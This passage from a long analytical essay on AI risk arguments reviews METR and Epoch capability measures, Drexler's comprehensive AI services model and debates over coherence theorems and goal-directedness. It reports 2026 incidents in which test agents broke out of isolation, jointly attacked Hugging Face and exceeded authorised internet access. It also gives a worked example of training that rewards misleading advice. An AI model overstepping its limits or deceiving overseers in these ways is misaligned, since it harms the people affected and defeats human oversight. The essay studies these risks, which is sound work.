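METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures something close to the time horizon that Garfinkel expected to grow gradually. It estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March, METR corrected its figures for recent models, lowering them by up to 20 per cent. In May, it estimated at least 16 hours for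 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most its tasks can reliably measure.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single index. Epoch reported in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later. Epoch puts the recent trend at 14 or 15 points a year, so the rise equals about fourteen months of progress. That is far too small to count as a large jump under AI Impacts' definition.

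So far progress looks more like smooth growth than a sudden jump, but it has been very fast. In METR's January figures, the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (less than fourfold a year) and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold a year). The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of the measure, or about eightfold a year. Even smooth growth this fast may not give institutions much time to prepare. A jump may also still come, because the strongest predictions of one concern systems much more capable than the best human scientists.

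Failures short of catastrophe have also occurred. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April.

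Both companies then held back some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Then on 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI responded by pausing all other training in which its most capable models used tools, along with testing and other uses that involved tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

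These incidents are largely the early warning that Garfinkel expected. Real systems failed in ways that were far from catastrophic, and outsiders could investigate and publish what they found. However, Hugging Face's disclosure came before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, which is a bad sign for laboratories' ability to monitor their own systems. The incidents are also little evidence about deception by a system that judges its chances of success well, because people know only about the failures they detect.

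The response was substantial but inadequate. Garfinkel had hoped people would not press on with systems that kept failing in alarming ways. OpenAI stopped some of its training, but another agent got past its limits about three weeks after the largest run restarted. The September pause is broader, and OpenAI says it will resume only when it is confident it has additional safeguards, though it will make that judgement itself. For trial and error to work, developers must fix each fault before they build a much more capable system. With time horizons doubling every three or four months, they have little time.

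## Must advanced AI be a single unified agent?

A sudden jump could put one machine ahead of every other, but it would not explain why anyone had built that machine as an agent with plans of its own. According to Drexler, most earlier studies of superintelligence assumed it would be such an agent. His model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is the most detailed attempt to describe advanced AI without that assumption.

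He denies the narrow premise that a system able to do whatever people can do must be a single agent with long-term goals of its own. He accepts that AI may come to outperform people at every task, that this may happen fast, and that people could build a dangerous agent if they chose to. But he claims they could have all the same capabilities without building a unified agent.

He starts from how people make AI systems and what the systems do. Research and development consists of many separate jobs, and the finished systems provide services, which are tasks performed for a client. Like his translation system, a typical service delivers a limited result using limited time and resources, and more money or a longer life would not improve it.

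### How AI can improve AI without a self-modifying agent

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1966. Drexler accepts the possibility but rejects the common assumption that the explosion would happen inside one system that keeps rewriting itself.

He instead starts from the assumption that AI will gradually take over all human tasks. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so AI would gradually take over those too. They include inventing training methods, writing tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. By 2017 programs were already searching for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what to search through.

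If machines do half the work of research, each hour of human effort yields twice as much progress as before. At 90 per cent it yields ten times as much, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. The human effort behind each advance shrinks towards zero, and Drexler calls this "asymptotically recursive" improvement. One program might propose a network, a second train it and a third test it, and the resulting program may later replace one of the three. Such a process could produce a self-modifying agent, but none of the programs in it has to modify itself.

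Drexler thinks the self-improving agent seems natural because the same person both learns a skill and uses it, but developers routinely separate learning from use in machines. In his example, a thousand self-driving cars collect a thousand hours of driving experience in an hour. The manufacturer pools the records, trains one new version, tests it and sends it to every car. A car that learned only from its own trips would improve far more slowly, and the manufacturer could not test each change before the car used it. So commercial pressure and safety both favour a fixed product that its makers upgrade from outside. This is one of the strongest parts of his case because it does not rely on anyone being careful.

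### The "C" in CAIS and the "G" in AGI

Drexler includes the service of developing new services, because a fixed list would always leave out some task that somebody could want and so would never amount to general intelligence. General intelligence is the ability to learn an open-ended range of tasks, and a set of services that can always be extended has the same range, so he says that the "comprehensive" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. A critic who thinks that an AGI agent could do something beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the model or must argue that nobody could build such a set of services.

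This makes the two models equal in scope by definition, but leaves open which is faster, cheaper or better. A town with a doctor, a plumber and a training college can in principle supply every skill its residents need, but it may still be slower than one person who already has all the skills.

Drexler also describes how a request might find the right service. He pictures every possible task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile covering part of that space. A request that falls into a gap between tiles goes to a slower service that builds what is missing.

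Neural networks already use spaces of this kind. They represent an image, a sentence or a product as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a program can compare two vectors by their cosine similarity. For vectors of length one, this is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the first number measures how much a task involves language and the second how much it involves law. A request to translate a contract might be (0.8, 0.6). A general translation service at (1, 0) scores 0.8, and a legal translation service at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the program chooses the legal service.

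Vectors used in practice can have thousands of entries, but the search is still quick. Drexler cites a method that the retailer Alibaba used to recommend products, which finds the hundred nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds. This shows that large-scale matching of tasks to services is practical. Such matching helps less with a task that needs several services to work closely together for a long time.

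### A service that designs and tests new services

Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its operating theatres. The stages below follow the ones that Drexler sets out for engineering design.

1. A conversation service asks the staff what they need and writes a plain description.
2. Another service turns the description into exact requirements, such as that no surgeon is in two theatres at once and every emergency gets a theatre within thirty minutes.
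3. A design service produces many candidate programs, runs them on simulated weeks and scores them against the requirements.
4. Rival services look for faults. One of them, a model that predicts what people approve of, flags a candidate that keeps postponing the same patient.
5. The managers compare the few candidates that remain and choose one. Other services monitor it in use, and the records help developers to build the next version.

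A single superintelligent agent could also do all this, but Drexler says it would have to perform the same stages internally, where nobody could inspect them. The two designs differ in where the goals, memory and authority are located.

| | One agent | Drexler's services |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent, behind everything it does | In the hospital's requirements; each service has only its own stage to complete |
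| Memory | The agent's own continuing experience | A shared library of designs and pooled records of use |
| Authority | With the agent, if it carries out its own plan | With the managers, who can reject every candidate |

None of the services has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Drexler adds that developers who optimise a component for speed and cost will strip out any activity that doesn't serve its task, leaving it "no spare time to daydream about world domination". That holds if the developers have measured the task correctly, but strong optimisation for the wrong measure will strip out whatever doesn't contribute to that measure.

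Advice is a hard case because a service that only makes proposals can still influence events through the people who read them. Suppose developers score the design service by how far the hospital's waiting times fall. Its best design would cut the average wait by ten days. An honest description has a 50 per cent chance of persuading the managers, and a misleading one has a 90 per cent chance. The expected score is five days for honesty and nine for deception, so training favours deception. Drexler proposes scoring the design by how far waiting times would fall if the managers adopted it. Both descriptions then score ten, so training no longer favours deception.

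The remedy depends on what a rejected design would have achieved, which nobody observes, so the developers have to estimate it. A service could then score well by exploiting errors in the estimate. Separately, Drexler points out that if several companies sell advice, the one whose advice is most appealing may win the most customers, even if the advice is harmful.

Drexler is more confident that people will keep authority over large decisions. He expects machines to take control in missile defence and high-frequency trading, which reward speed, but strategy can be decided more slowly. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, although that strategy provides for a very fast response. Drexler argues that a system able to make excellent decisions can instead offer excellent options, and a leader can pick one in seconds if necessary. This argument is persuasive for presidents,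 who have good reason to guard their power, but less so for the thousands of smaller decisions in which a firm gains by removing the person who approves them. Choosing among options also keeps people in control only if they can tell good options from bad ones.

### The dangers Drexler keeps

Drexler accepts that CAIS would make a superintelligent agent easier to build, since services that can build anything on request can build that too. He thinks people want one so much that somebody will probably succeed unless others actively stop them. But he disputes that there is a commercial or military need for one. If services already do everything useful, the people who build a self-modifying agent will be reckless, malicious or curious, and they will not be the only ones with advanced AI.

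The order of arrival therefore matters a great deal to him. In his account, people already have superhuman help with planning and security when a superintelligent agent appears, whereas in the older stories they have nothing comparable when they confront it. That help might still not be enough.

Drexler also expects trouble from services that work as intended. Criminals and hostile states can use them, and companies can use them to make games more addictive or to please customers while harming them. Competition makes this worse, because harmful products may sell best. Services that are harmless separately might also together behave like an agent that nobody designed. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and asks for more research on where the danger begins. This is a large concession, because the safety of his proposal depends on people noticing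 when services have become unsafe agents, and he cannot say exactly when that happens.

### Why tools might turn into agents

The debate is older than CAIS. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which plans a route and shows it to a driver, who decides where to go. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, published the best-known reply in 2016. He argued that agents would outperform tools in two ways.

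The first argument is economic. A system that acts on its own will beat one that has to wait for a person to approve each action, and in a market such as share trading the delay alone could be ruinous. Drexler concedes this for fast decisions, and his reply about slow ones is reasonable but incomplete.

Gwern's second argument applies even to a system that only answers questions. He held that a system thinks better when it can choose its actions, such as which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, when to consult a database and which experiment to run next. Similarly, a doctor who can order tests will usually diagnose better than one limited to a fixed file.

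This is a good argument for building systems that take actions, but a weaker one for building systems with long-term goals, because a doctor can order tests without wanting anything beyond the diagnosis. Drexler's model also allows for agents, provided their tasks are limited. The main disagreement is about how long and how broad the most valuable tasks are. A one-hour diagnosis limits what the system has reason to do, but running a clinic for ten years limits it much less, since money, staff and influence would all help.

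Richard Ngo doubted that the hardest jobs, such as running a company, divide neatly into tasks. He argued that a chief executive has to keep finance, law, staff and competitors in mind at once, and that nobody can supply thousands of practice companies to train a specialised service. Drexler could answer that large organisations already achieve more than any individual by dividing up the work, and that coordination can be a service too. But a coordinating service that has wide knowledge, works towards a distant deadline and can give orders to other services is hard to distinguish from the agent he hoped to avoid.

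Rohin Shah, who published a summary of Drexler's report in January 2019, thought it plausible that services would come first. But he thought integrated agents might eventually win on efficiency, because developers often get better results by training one system on a whole problem than by joining separate parts. Drexler replies to such arguments that a single system has to contain the same complexity. This is true, but developers do not have to design the complexity themselves if training can produce it.

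Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, brought the model to a wider audience. His review, in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Book Review* (2019), compares services to physical machines. A single human body had to evolve to run, lift and fight, but engineers built a car, a crane and a gun as separate machines. Alexander found the general idea close to common sense and was troubled that he had not thought of it while reading Bostrom's book.

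Alexander still had three doubts. First, some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, offer few past examples and seem to need a general understanding of the world. Drexler agrees that such tasks need this understanding but denies that it requires an agent. Second, Alexander wondered whether agents might simply be easier to train, for instance in simulated worlds, much as humans evolved in the real one. Third, he noted that natural minds constantly decide where to look and what to read, and that machines that do the same may one day outperform those that don't, which resembles Gwern's second argument. He expected pressure to build agents in the end and said he did not understand why Drexler disagreed.

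The review understates how quickly AI could advance under CAIS. According to Slate Star Codex Abridged, human researchers would still have to turn the insights of AI services into new systems, and automating every part of AI research would be an odd project that few people would choose. In Drexler's model, however, people automate more and more of AI research because it is useful, and progress may become very fast. CAIS therefore still includes an intelligence explosion, but without a self-modifying agent.

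### The forecast after large language models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report appeared. Drexler had pictured specialised systems for specialised jobs, but the technology that followed could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions without a separate system for each.

Looking back in 2023, Drexler accepted that large language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general system would be harder to build than a collection of narrower ones. He also said that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. Shah's reservation about efficiency therefore held up better than Drexler's original argument. However, developers still adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training and written instructions, and Drexler pointed out that this makes specialised services easier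 to produce.

Other parts of Drexler's forecast were accurate. Language models learned a great deal about the world from text, without having to act in it. This supports his separation of learning from acting and answers Alexander's worry that broad understanding might come only from systems that had struggled to survive in a simulated world. Developers train AI systems using models that predict human approval. They also use language models to produce training data and grade other models' answers, so AI helps to improve AI without any model rewriting itself.

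By 2026 the leading companies were building a small number of general models and running many copies of each at once. A copy usually begins with written instructions and a task, and stops when the task is over. Any longer-term memory is stored in files outside the model. Much of this matches the services column of the table above. The main difference is that one network now performs most of the stages that Drexler assigned to separate services.

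That difference weakens the checks between services. Drexler relied on diverse, independent systems to propose, criticise and test, and he thought people could readily prevent them from colluding. If the same model writes and reviews a design, it may miss its own errors. The attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart is the kind of unplanned joint behaviour he had listed as a risk, and it is evidence that such behaviour is harder to prevent than he suggested.

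Drexler's forecast about demand did worse. He thought there would be remarkably little incentive to build self-modifying agents, and no leading product rewrites itself in pursuit of its own aims. But customers clearly want agents. Companies sell systems that plan, use software, and write and run code for hours with little supervision, much as Gwern predicted. Drexler could count these systems as services, since each works on a limited task for a client, but then his forecast would fit almost anything a company could sell and lose most of its value as a prediction.

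AI systems have also arrived in a less favourable order than Drexler hoped. Chatbots did come before capable agents, but only by a few years, and developers could turn a chatbot into an agent by adding a set of tools and a program that lets the model keep working. Agents are therefore spreading before anyone has the broad range of superhuman services that was supposed to help control them. Drexler acknowledged the difficulty in 2023, writing that a language model can have no goals and still play the part of an agent that does, and that playing the part amounts to becoming one.

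The premise Drexler denied nevertheless looks false for the systems that exist. General models do a very wide range of work without having needed long-term goals of their own to become capable of it. Defenders of the basic case can no longer treat such goals as part of what general intelligence means, and have to explain where they would come from. But customers now largely decide what goals, memory and authority a system has. Anyone can give a general model an aim that would take months, a file for its notes and permission to spend money. Models can also complete longer and longer tasks, as measured by METR's time horizons, so the limits that made Drexler's services seem safe are loosening.

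## Do coherence theorems show that capable AI will pursue goals?

If an AI system can be generally capable without long-term goals of its own, defenders of the basic case need another reason to expect such goals. One long-standing answer is the coherence argument, which comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Critics and defenders have argued since 2018 about how much of the argument is mathematics and how much depends on assumptions about the system.

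### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known theorem behind the argument comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It is about an agent that chooses between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Write X ≿ Y if the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the theorem's four conditions, or axioms:

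- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any probability p between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of a third lottery to both sides does not change the preference.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. The agent will risk the worst lottery for a good enough chance of the best one, but not for a very poor chance.

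The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ xᵢu(oᵢ) ≥ Σ yᵢu(oᵢ).

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the probabilities that X and Y give to outcome oᵢ, and each sum is a lottery's expected utility. Suppose an apple has a utility of 1, a banana 0.6 and a pear 0. The agent prefers a guaranteed banana to an even chance of an apple or a pear, which has an expected utility of 0.5. But it would prefer the gamble if the chance of an apple were 70 per cent.

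Money-pump arguments, like the one about the shopper and her fruit, are meant to show that breaking an axiom leaves an agent worse off. The theorem itself isn't about losing money. In an example that Richard Ngo discusses, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. No utility function over the three cities fits his choices, because it would have to rank San Jose above San Francisco, Berkeley above San Jose, and San Francisco above Berkeley.

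Thornley traces this reasoning about AI to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. Yudkowsky developed it in several essays, including Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He argued that strong enough optimisation should remove any inconsistency that a human could predict, since the machine or the process that built it could find it too. A very capable AI would therefore look to humans like a utility maximiser. Many readers added that utility maximisers with slightly wrong goals are dangerous, and concluded that the mathematics alone gave grounds for alarm.

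### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah replied in December 2018 that the theorem, taken alone, does not exclude any behaviour at all. His argument has four steps.

1. Take any machine, and suppose that a fixed rule determines what it does after each possible history, meaning everything that has happened so far.
2. Define a utility function over complete histories. Give a utility of 1 to the history that the machine's rule produces, and 0 to every other history. If chance also affects events, give 1 to every history in which the machine always follows its rule.
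3. The machine is then certain to get a utility of 1, and no other behaviour could do better. It is maximising expected utility.
4. The same construction works for every machine, so knowing that a machine maximises some utility function reveals nothing about what it will do.

A robot that only twitches at random can count as a perfect utility maximiser. If a random number generator makes it jerk left or right once a second, there are eight possible sequences over three seconds. When the robot goes left, right, left, it maximises a utility function that gives 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven. If it breaks down at noon, a utility function can likewise give 1 to the history in which that happens. Yet the robot does not gather resources or resist being switched off.

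One reader objected that a twitching robot might seize resources to make sure it could keep twitching. Shah agreed that a superintelligent machine trying to maximise its twitching would be a threat, but said this robot isn't trying to do anything. Its utility function is an observer's description of its behaviour and isn't part of the robot. He did expect most machines that choose actions by calculating with an explicit utility function to behave as if they had goals.

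Shah later explained the theorem as a way to describe choices briefly. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs to compare, but if the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes covers them all. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but ten utilities are enough to describe every choice between them. The theorem doesn't restrict what those utilities are, and how dangerous an AI is depends on them.

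He also asked what the theorem would require in a world without chance, where an AI could foresee every result of its actions. Most of the axioms would no longer matter, leaving transitivity as the main requirement. If AI is dangerous in an uncertain world, it should also be dangerous in a fully predictable one, but it is hard to believe that transitivity alone could show that a machine would kill everyone. This strongly suggests that the alarming conclusion always depended on an extra assumption about what the machine wants.

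Shah still thought people were likely to build advanced AI systems that pursue goals, but he based this on people and how they build machines rather than on coherence theorems.

### States and histories

Letting a utility function depend on the whole history of the world may seem like cheating, because the traveller could then say that he simply likes going round in circles. Ngo asked whether a stricter definition could rescue Yudkowsky's argument in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (February 2019).

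The theorem is about an agent's preferences at a single moment, between outcomes of which only one will happen. Yudkowsky's argument is about observable behaviour over time, so applying the theorem to it requires deciding what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are complete histories, no behaviour is incoherent. If they are states of the world at one instant, the traveller's circle does look incoherent, but Ngo found three problems with this definition.

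No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Ngo did not press this objection, because a very capable AI would have good reason to protect its utility function from change.

He gave more weight to the fact that many sensible goals are not about states. Suppose a writer wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not contain enough information to tell whether she succeeded, because records can be lost or forged. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Drexler's services, with their limits on time and resources, also depend on both the result and how it comes about.

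The last problem is that the world never returns to exactly the same state. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco, he is older and has new memories, so strictly speaking he paid to end up in a different state. Similarly, a person who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later looks inconsistent only because observers ignore the tiny differences between the two offers, and the theorem does not require a machine to ignore them.

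The stricter definition would work only if it counted just the features of the world that humans find important, and Ngo thought the standard arguments no longer applied after that change. He proposed to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later lost confidence in the two definitions but stood by his broad argument.

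His last objection may be too strong, because it would also imply that nobody could catch a human in an inconsistency. Yet people notice inconsistencies in themselves and try to correct them. They can do this because they know something about their own preferences as well as their behaviour.

### Limits on what the agent cares about

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez thought Shah's argument was technically sound but missed an important connection between coherence and goals. The connection is easiest to see when the utility function can depend only on certain things.

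Suppose an agent cares only about which room it is in at the end of the day, and can walk from any room to any other. Its rule is to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it stays even though it could go to the hall, so it must value the kitchen at least as much as the hall. It also stays if it starts in the hall, so it must value the two equally. The same reasoning applies to every pair of rooms, so the agent must be indifferent between them all. An agent that always goes to the kitchen, by contrast, could prefer being there. When preferences are only about the final room, coherence therefore limits which preferences can explain an agent's behaviour.

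The limit is hard to justify, but it could perhaps be justified by the fact that real machines have to be fairly simple. If a machine could make any one of ten observations each second, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories after a hundred seconds, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store a separate response to each, so it must ignore most of the differences between them. But simplicity doesn't guarantee goals. The twitching robot is simple, and so is a machine that always takes the option labelled "A". That machine's utility function is simple too, even though its choices don't depend on their consequences.

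Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, and wrote that Shah's objection misunderstood the original argument. He said that if training scores later outcomes, it will penalise strategies that run in circles, and so will remove strange preferences for particular histories. A commenter answered that this combines the claim that the AI will care about outcomes with the claim that a highly competent AI that cares about outcomes will act dangerously. Shah's point was that the first claim needs its own argument. Training may well provide one, but the case then depends on facts about training that coherence theorems don't contain.

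The same commenter imagined a class of teenagers playing at a stock market. They don't care how much pretend money they end up with, but they want the share prices to show their favourite silly numbers. Anyone watching could easily profit at their expense, yet the teenagers would be getting what they wanted. Another commenter replied that they would soon run out of money, and that consistent traders would then dominate the market. This is a fair reply, but the real pressure towards coherence it identifies exists only where agents that waste resources lose influence, and not every AI system will be in that position.

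### Grace's case for a weaker pressure

In 2021 Grace accepted that an agent can be coherent without seeming to have goals, but argued that coherence still matters. Shah had argued about what is logically possible, but a forecast depends on what is probable, and coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out.

She also argued that finding a utility function that fits a machine's behaviour does not show that the machine is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it really has. She compared two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are chatting happily, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably move once the couple settle their argument. Similarly, a creature that twitches because its preferences conflict may change its behaviour if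 it can notice the conflict and do something about it.

Her more realistic example is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It pays $7 for a version with morning classes, then saves a dollar by switching to one that allows only evening visits. The owner now pays a dollar more than at the start and can't attend the morning classes. Although an observer could invent a utility function that favours this sequence, the assistant has a reason to change if it in fact wants a good membership and a low price, and merely weighs them differently in each comparison. Its makers have the same reason to change it, and more consistent rivals may replace it.

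Grace thought such corrections would usually make a system more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will then waste less and so push harder towards what it already wanted. Similarly, a company that gets a new chief executive with a different plan every week achieves less than one that keeps to any single plan.

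She saw limits to this pressure towards coherence. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, so it can't always be strong. A machine that has nothing like preferences may not be subject to it at all. And an agent that consistently values red balls more highly on Tuesdays has no internal conflict to resolve, even if its behaviour might cost its owner money.

In 2022 Grace added a reason to doubt that self-correction leads reliably to coherence. Imagine an agent with these preferences:

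apples ≻ bananas = oranges ≻ pears ≻ apples

It notices that it treats oranges as better than pears in a direct comparison, but as worse when it reasons through apples and bananas. It decides to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally:

apples ≻ bananas = oranges = pears ≻ apples

The preferences still form a cycle, though they no longer conflict directly. Suppose the agent will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers, and will swap fruits it values equally for free. Starting with an apple, it pays a penny for a pear, swaps the pear for an orange and the orange for a banana, then pays another penny for an apple. It now loses two pennies per round instead of three. Grace called the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones. That is a little harsh, since the agent loses less, but a trader who repeated the cycle could still take everything it owns. A better repair would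 have been to stop preferring pears to apples. Grace was unsure but guessed that failed repairs like this one are rarer than successful ones.

### Do coherence theorems exist?

Thornley disputed an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety had often claimed that certain theorems show that an agent will be open to avoidable losses unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. He went through the theorems they cited and found that none shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is relevant to losses only when combined with a money-pump argument, and money-pump arguments depend on assumptions that may be false. Some of the other results concern only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

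His main doubt was about completeness. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may still prefer neither, because the two things are too unlike to compare so finely. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap is not an expected utility maximiser. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, say that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life.

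There is a money pump for this case too. The woman trades the egg for the album, then trades the album for the egg minus a dollar. She had no preference against either trade, but she ends up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that she can avoid this with a simple policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Refusing does not go against any of her preferences, since she never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

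Thornley shows that the policy protects an agent from every money pump of this type, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. The policy is a good answer to the claim that capable agents must have complete preferences. The agent must remember what it has refused, so its choices depend on the past, but Ngo had already argued that reasonable agents can care about the past.

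Shah objected that all theorems have assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem of his own. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation x to situation y, negative if it would demand payment. Suppose no round trip costs it money overall. Then if A(x, y) and A(y, z) are both positive, A(z, x) must be negative, because otherwise going from x to y to z and back to x would cost the agent money. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it excludes only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. It also assumes that the agent can put a price on every move.

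By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on most of the substance. Both accepted that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses, and that coherence theorems alone cannot support an argument for AI risk. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had only left out some conditions when they put the mathematics into English.

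Adam Bales reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to Harris's summary, Bales rejects three claims that the full argument needs: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people could predict what such a maximiser would do. He notes that no one has found a true money pump against agents that violate the continuity axiom. Such an agent might, for example, pay a penny to avoid any risk of a particular disaster, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a trillion. That may be unwise, but the penny removes the risk, so paying it is not a guaranteed loss. Shah had already allowed that an agent might remain open to exploitation because the fault was not worth fixing. Bales thinks finding the right formal model of advanced AI may matter less than finding out what goals, if any, it is likely to develop.

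A more generous reading of Yudkowsky is that he started with an agent that already pursues goals and argued that expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critic of his forecasts wrote that comments by Shah and another reader had drawn attention to a more positive interpretation. The critic was not sure it was correct, but would now add caveats to the criticism of Yudkowsky's coherence arguments or leave it out.

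On that reading, the argument largely holds, as long as the agent's preferences are complete and concern outcomes. The reading also fits Grace's list, which applies the argument only to systems that already have some goal-directedness. The theorems therefore don't rule out building a capable system without long-term goals. But if a system already has several conflicting goals and some ability to revise them, the coherence argument is a reason to expect it to become more single-minded.

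## Would training and markets produce strongly goal-directed AI anyway?

Coherence arguments apply only to systems that already have some goals. The other two reasons Grace lists for expecting AI to have goals are commercial demand and training. Her main objection to both is that "goal-directed" changes meaning partway through the basic case. The kind of goal-directedness buyers want may be much weaker than the kind that makes an AI dangerous.

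In the basic case, buyers want a system that tends to bring about some outcome. But the claim that most goals would be disastrous works best for a utility maximiser, which has a reason to control anything that affects its outcome, potentially including every resource in the universe. A system that merely tends towards an outcome may pass up most chances to promote it. A similar argument would be that employers want ambitious staff, that ambitious people will betray anyone to get to the top, and that employers therefore want staff who will betray anyone. That argument fails because employers want people who work hard towards a target, while betrayal takes far more extreme ambition.

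### What buyers pay for

Perfect utility maximisation would take more computation than any physical machine can do, so Grace counts every real goal-directed system as a pseudo-agent. Her examples form a scale from a simple thermostat to an empire-building maximiser. A thermostat with a cleverer rule for adjusting the heat falls in between, followed by one that also controls the windows. She suspects that a single scale is too simple, because a system's tendency to make itself more consistent may have little to do with how consistent it is now.

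Her house-tidying machine is a "weak pseudo-agent", a system that makes an outcome much more likely but acts less like a maximiser than a human does. Because the machine only follows fixed rules, it would be unlikely to invent a strange new method, and it might fail in unfamiliar conditions. She thinks a similar machine could manage someone's social media.

Stronger goal-directedness saves buyers some planning. With a system that has no goals, a person has to decide how to pursue the objective and ask for each piece of work. A goal-directed system takes over some of that planning, and a maximiser would take over all of it. But if a slightly wrong goal makes a powerful maximiser catastrophic, it should also make weaker ones a nuisance. A shop that asks such a system for more sales might find everything sold below cost. Buyers would then prefer a system that gets most of the results with tolerable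 side effects. Grace expects them to choose more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people, but she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of it. As minor evidence, she notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

The argument uses the basic case's own prediction of harm against it, because the more harm maximisers do, the less anyone should want to buy one. This works well for damage that customers can see, but is weaker when the damage stays hidden, as with sensor tampering, because the owner then asks for more.

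Grace was less sure about training, saying she did not know what kind of system machine learning most naturally produces. She guessed that the systems of 2022 were more like the rule-following house-tidier, but added that people were not worried about those systems.

### Six traits of an agent

Ngo had already divided agency into parts in his 2020 report. He first distinguished the objective that designers select a system for from any goal the system itself has. For example, evolution gave insects the instincts to maintain complex societies, but no insect is trying to maintain one. He then listed six traits of a system that pursues its own goals, each of which comes in degrees.

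- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A model trained only on third-person data might know a great deal about the world but have no place for itself in that knowledge.
- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A question-answering system might consider only plans for solving one sub-question after another.
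- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. Humans do this only partly, since they often follow rules about what they may do.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects over large distances and long periods. A system that cares only about small events may ignore everything else it causes.
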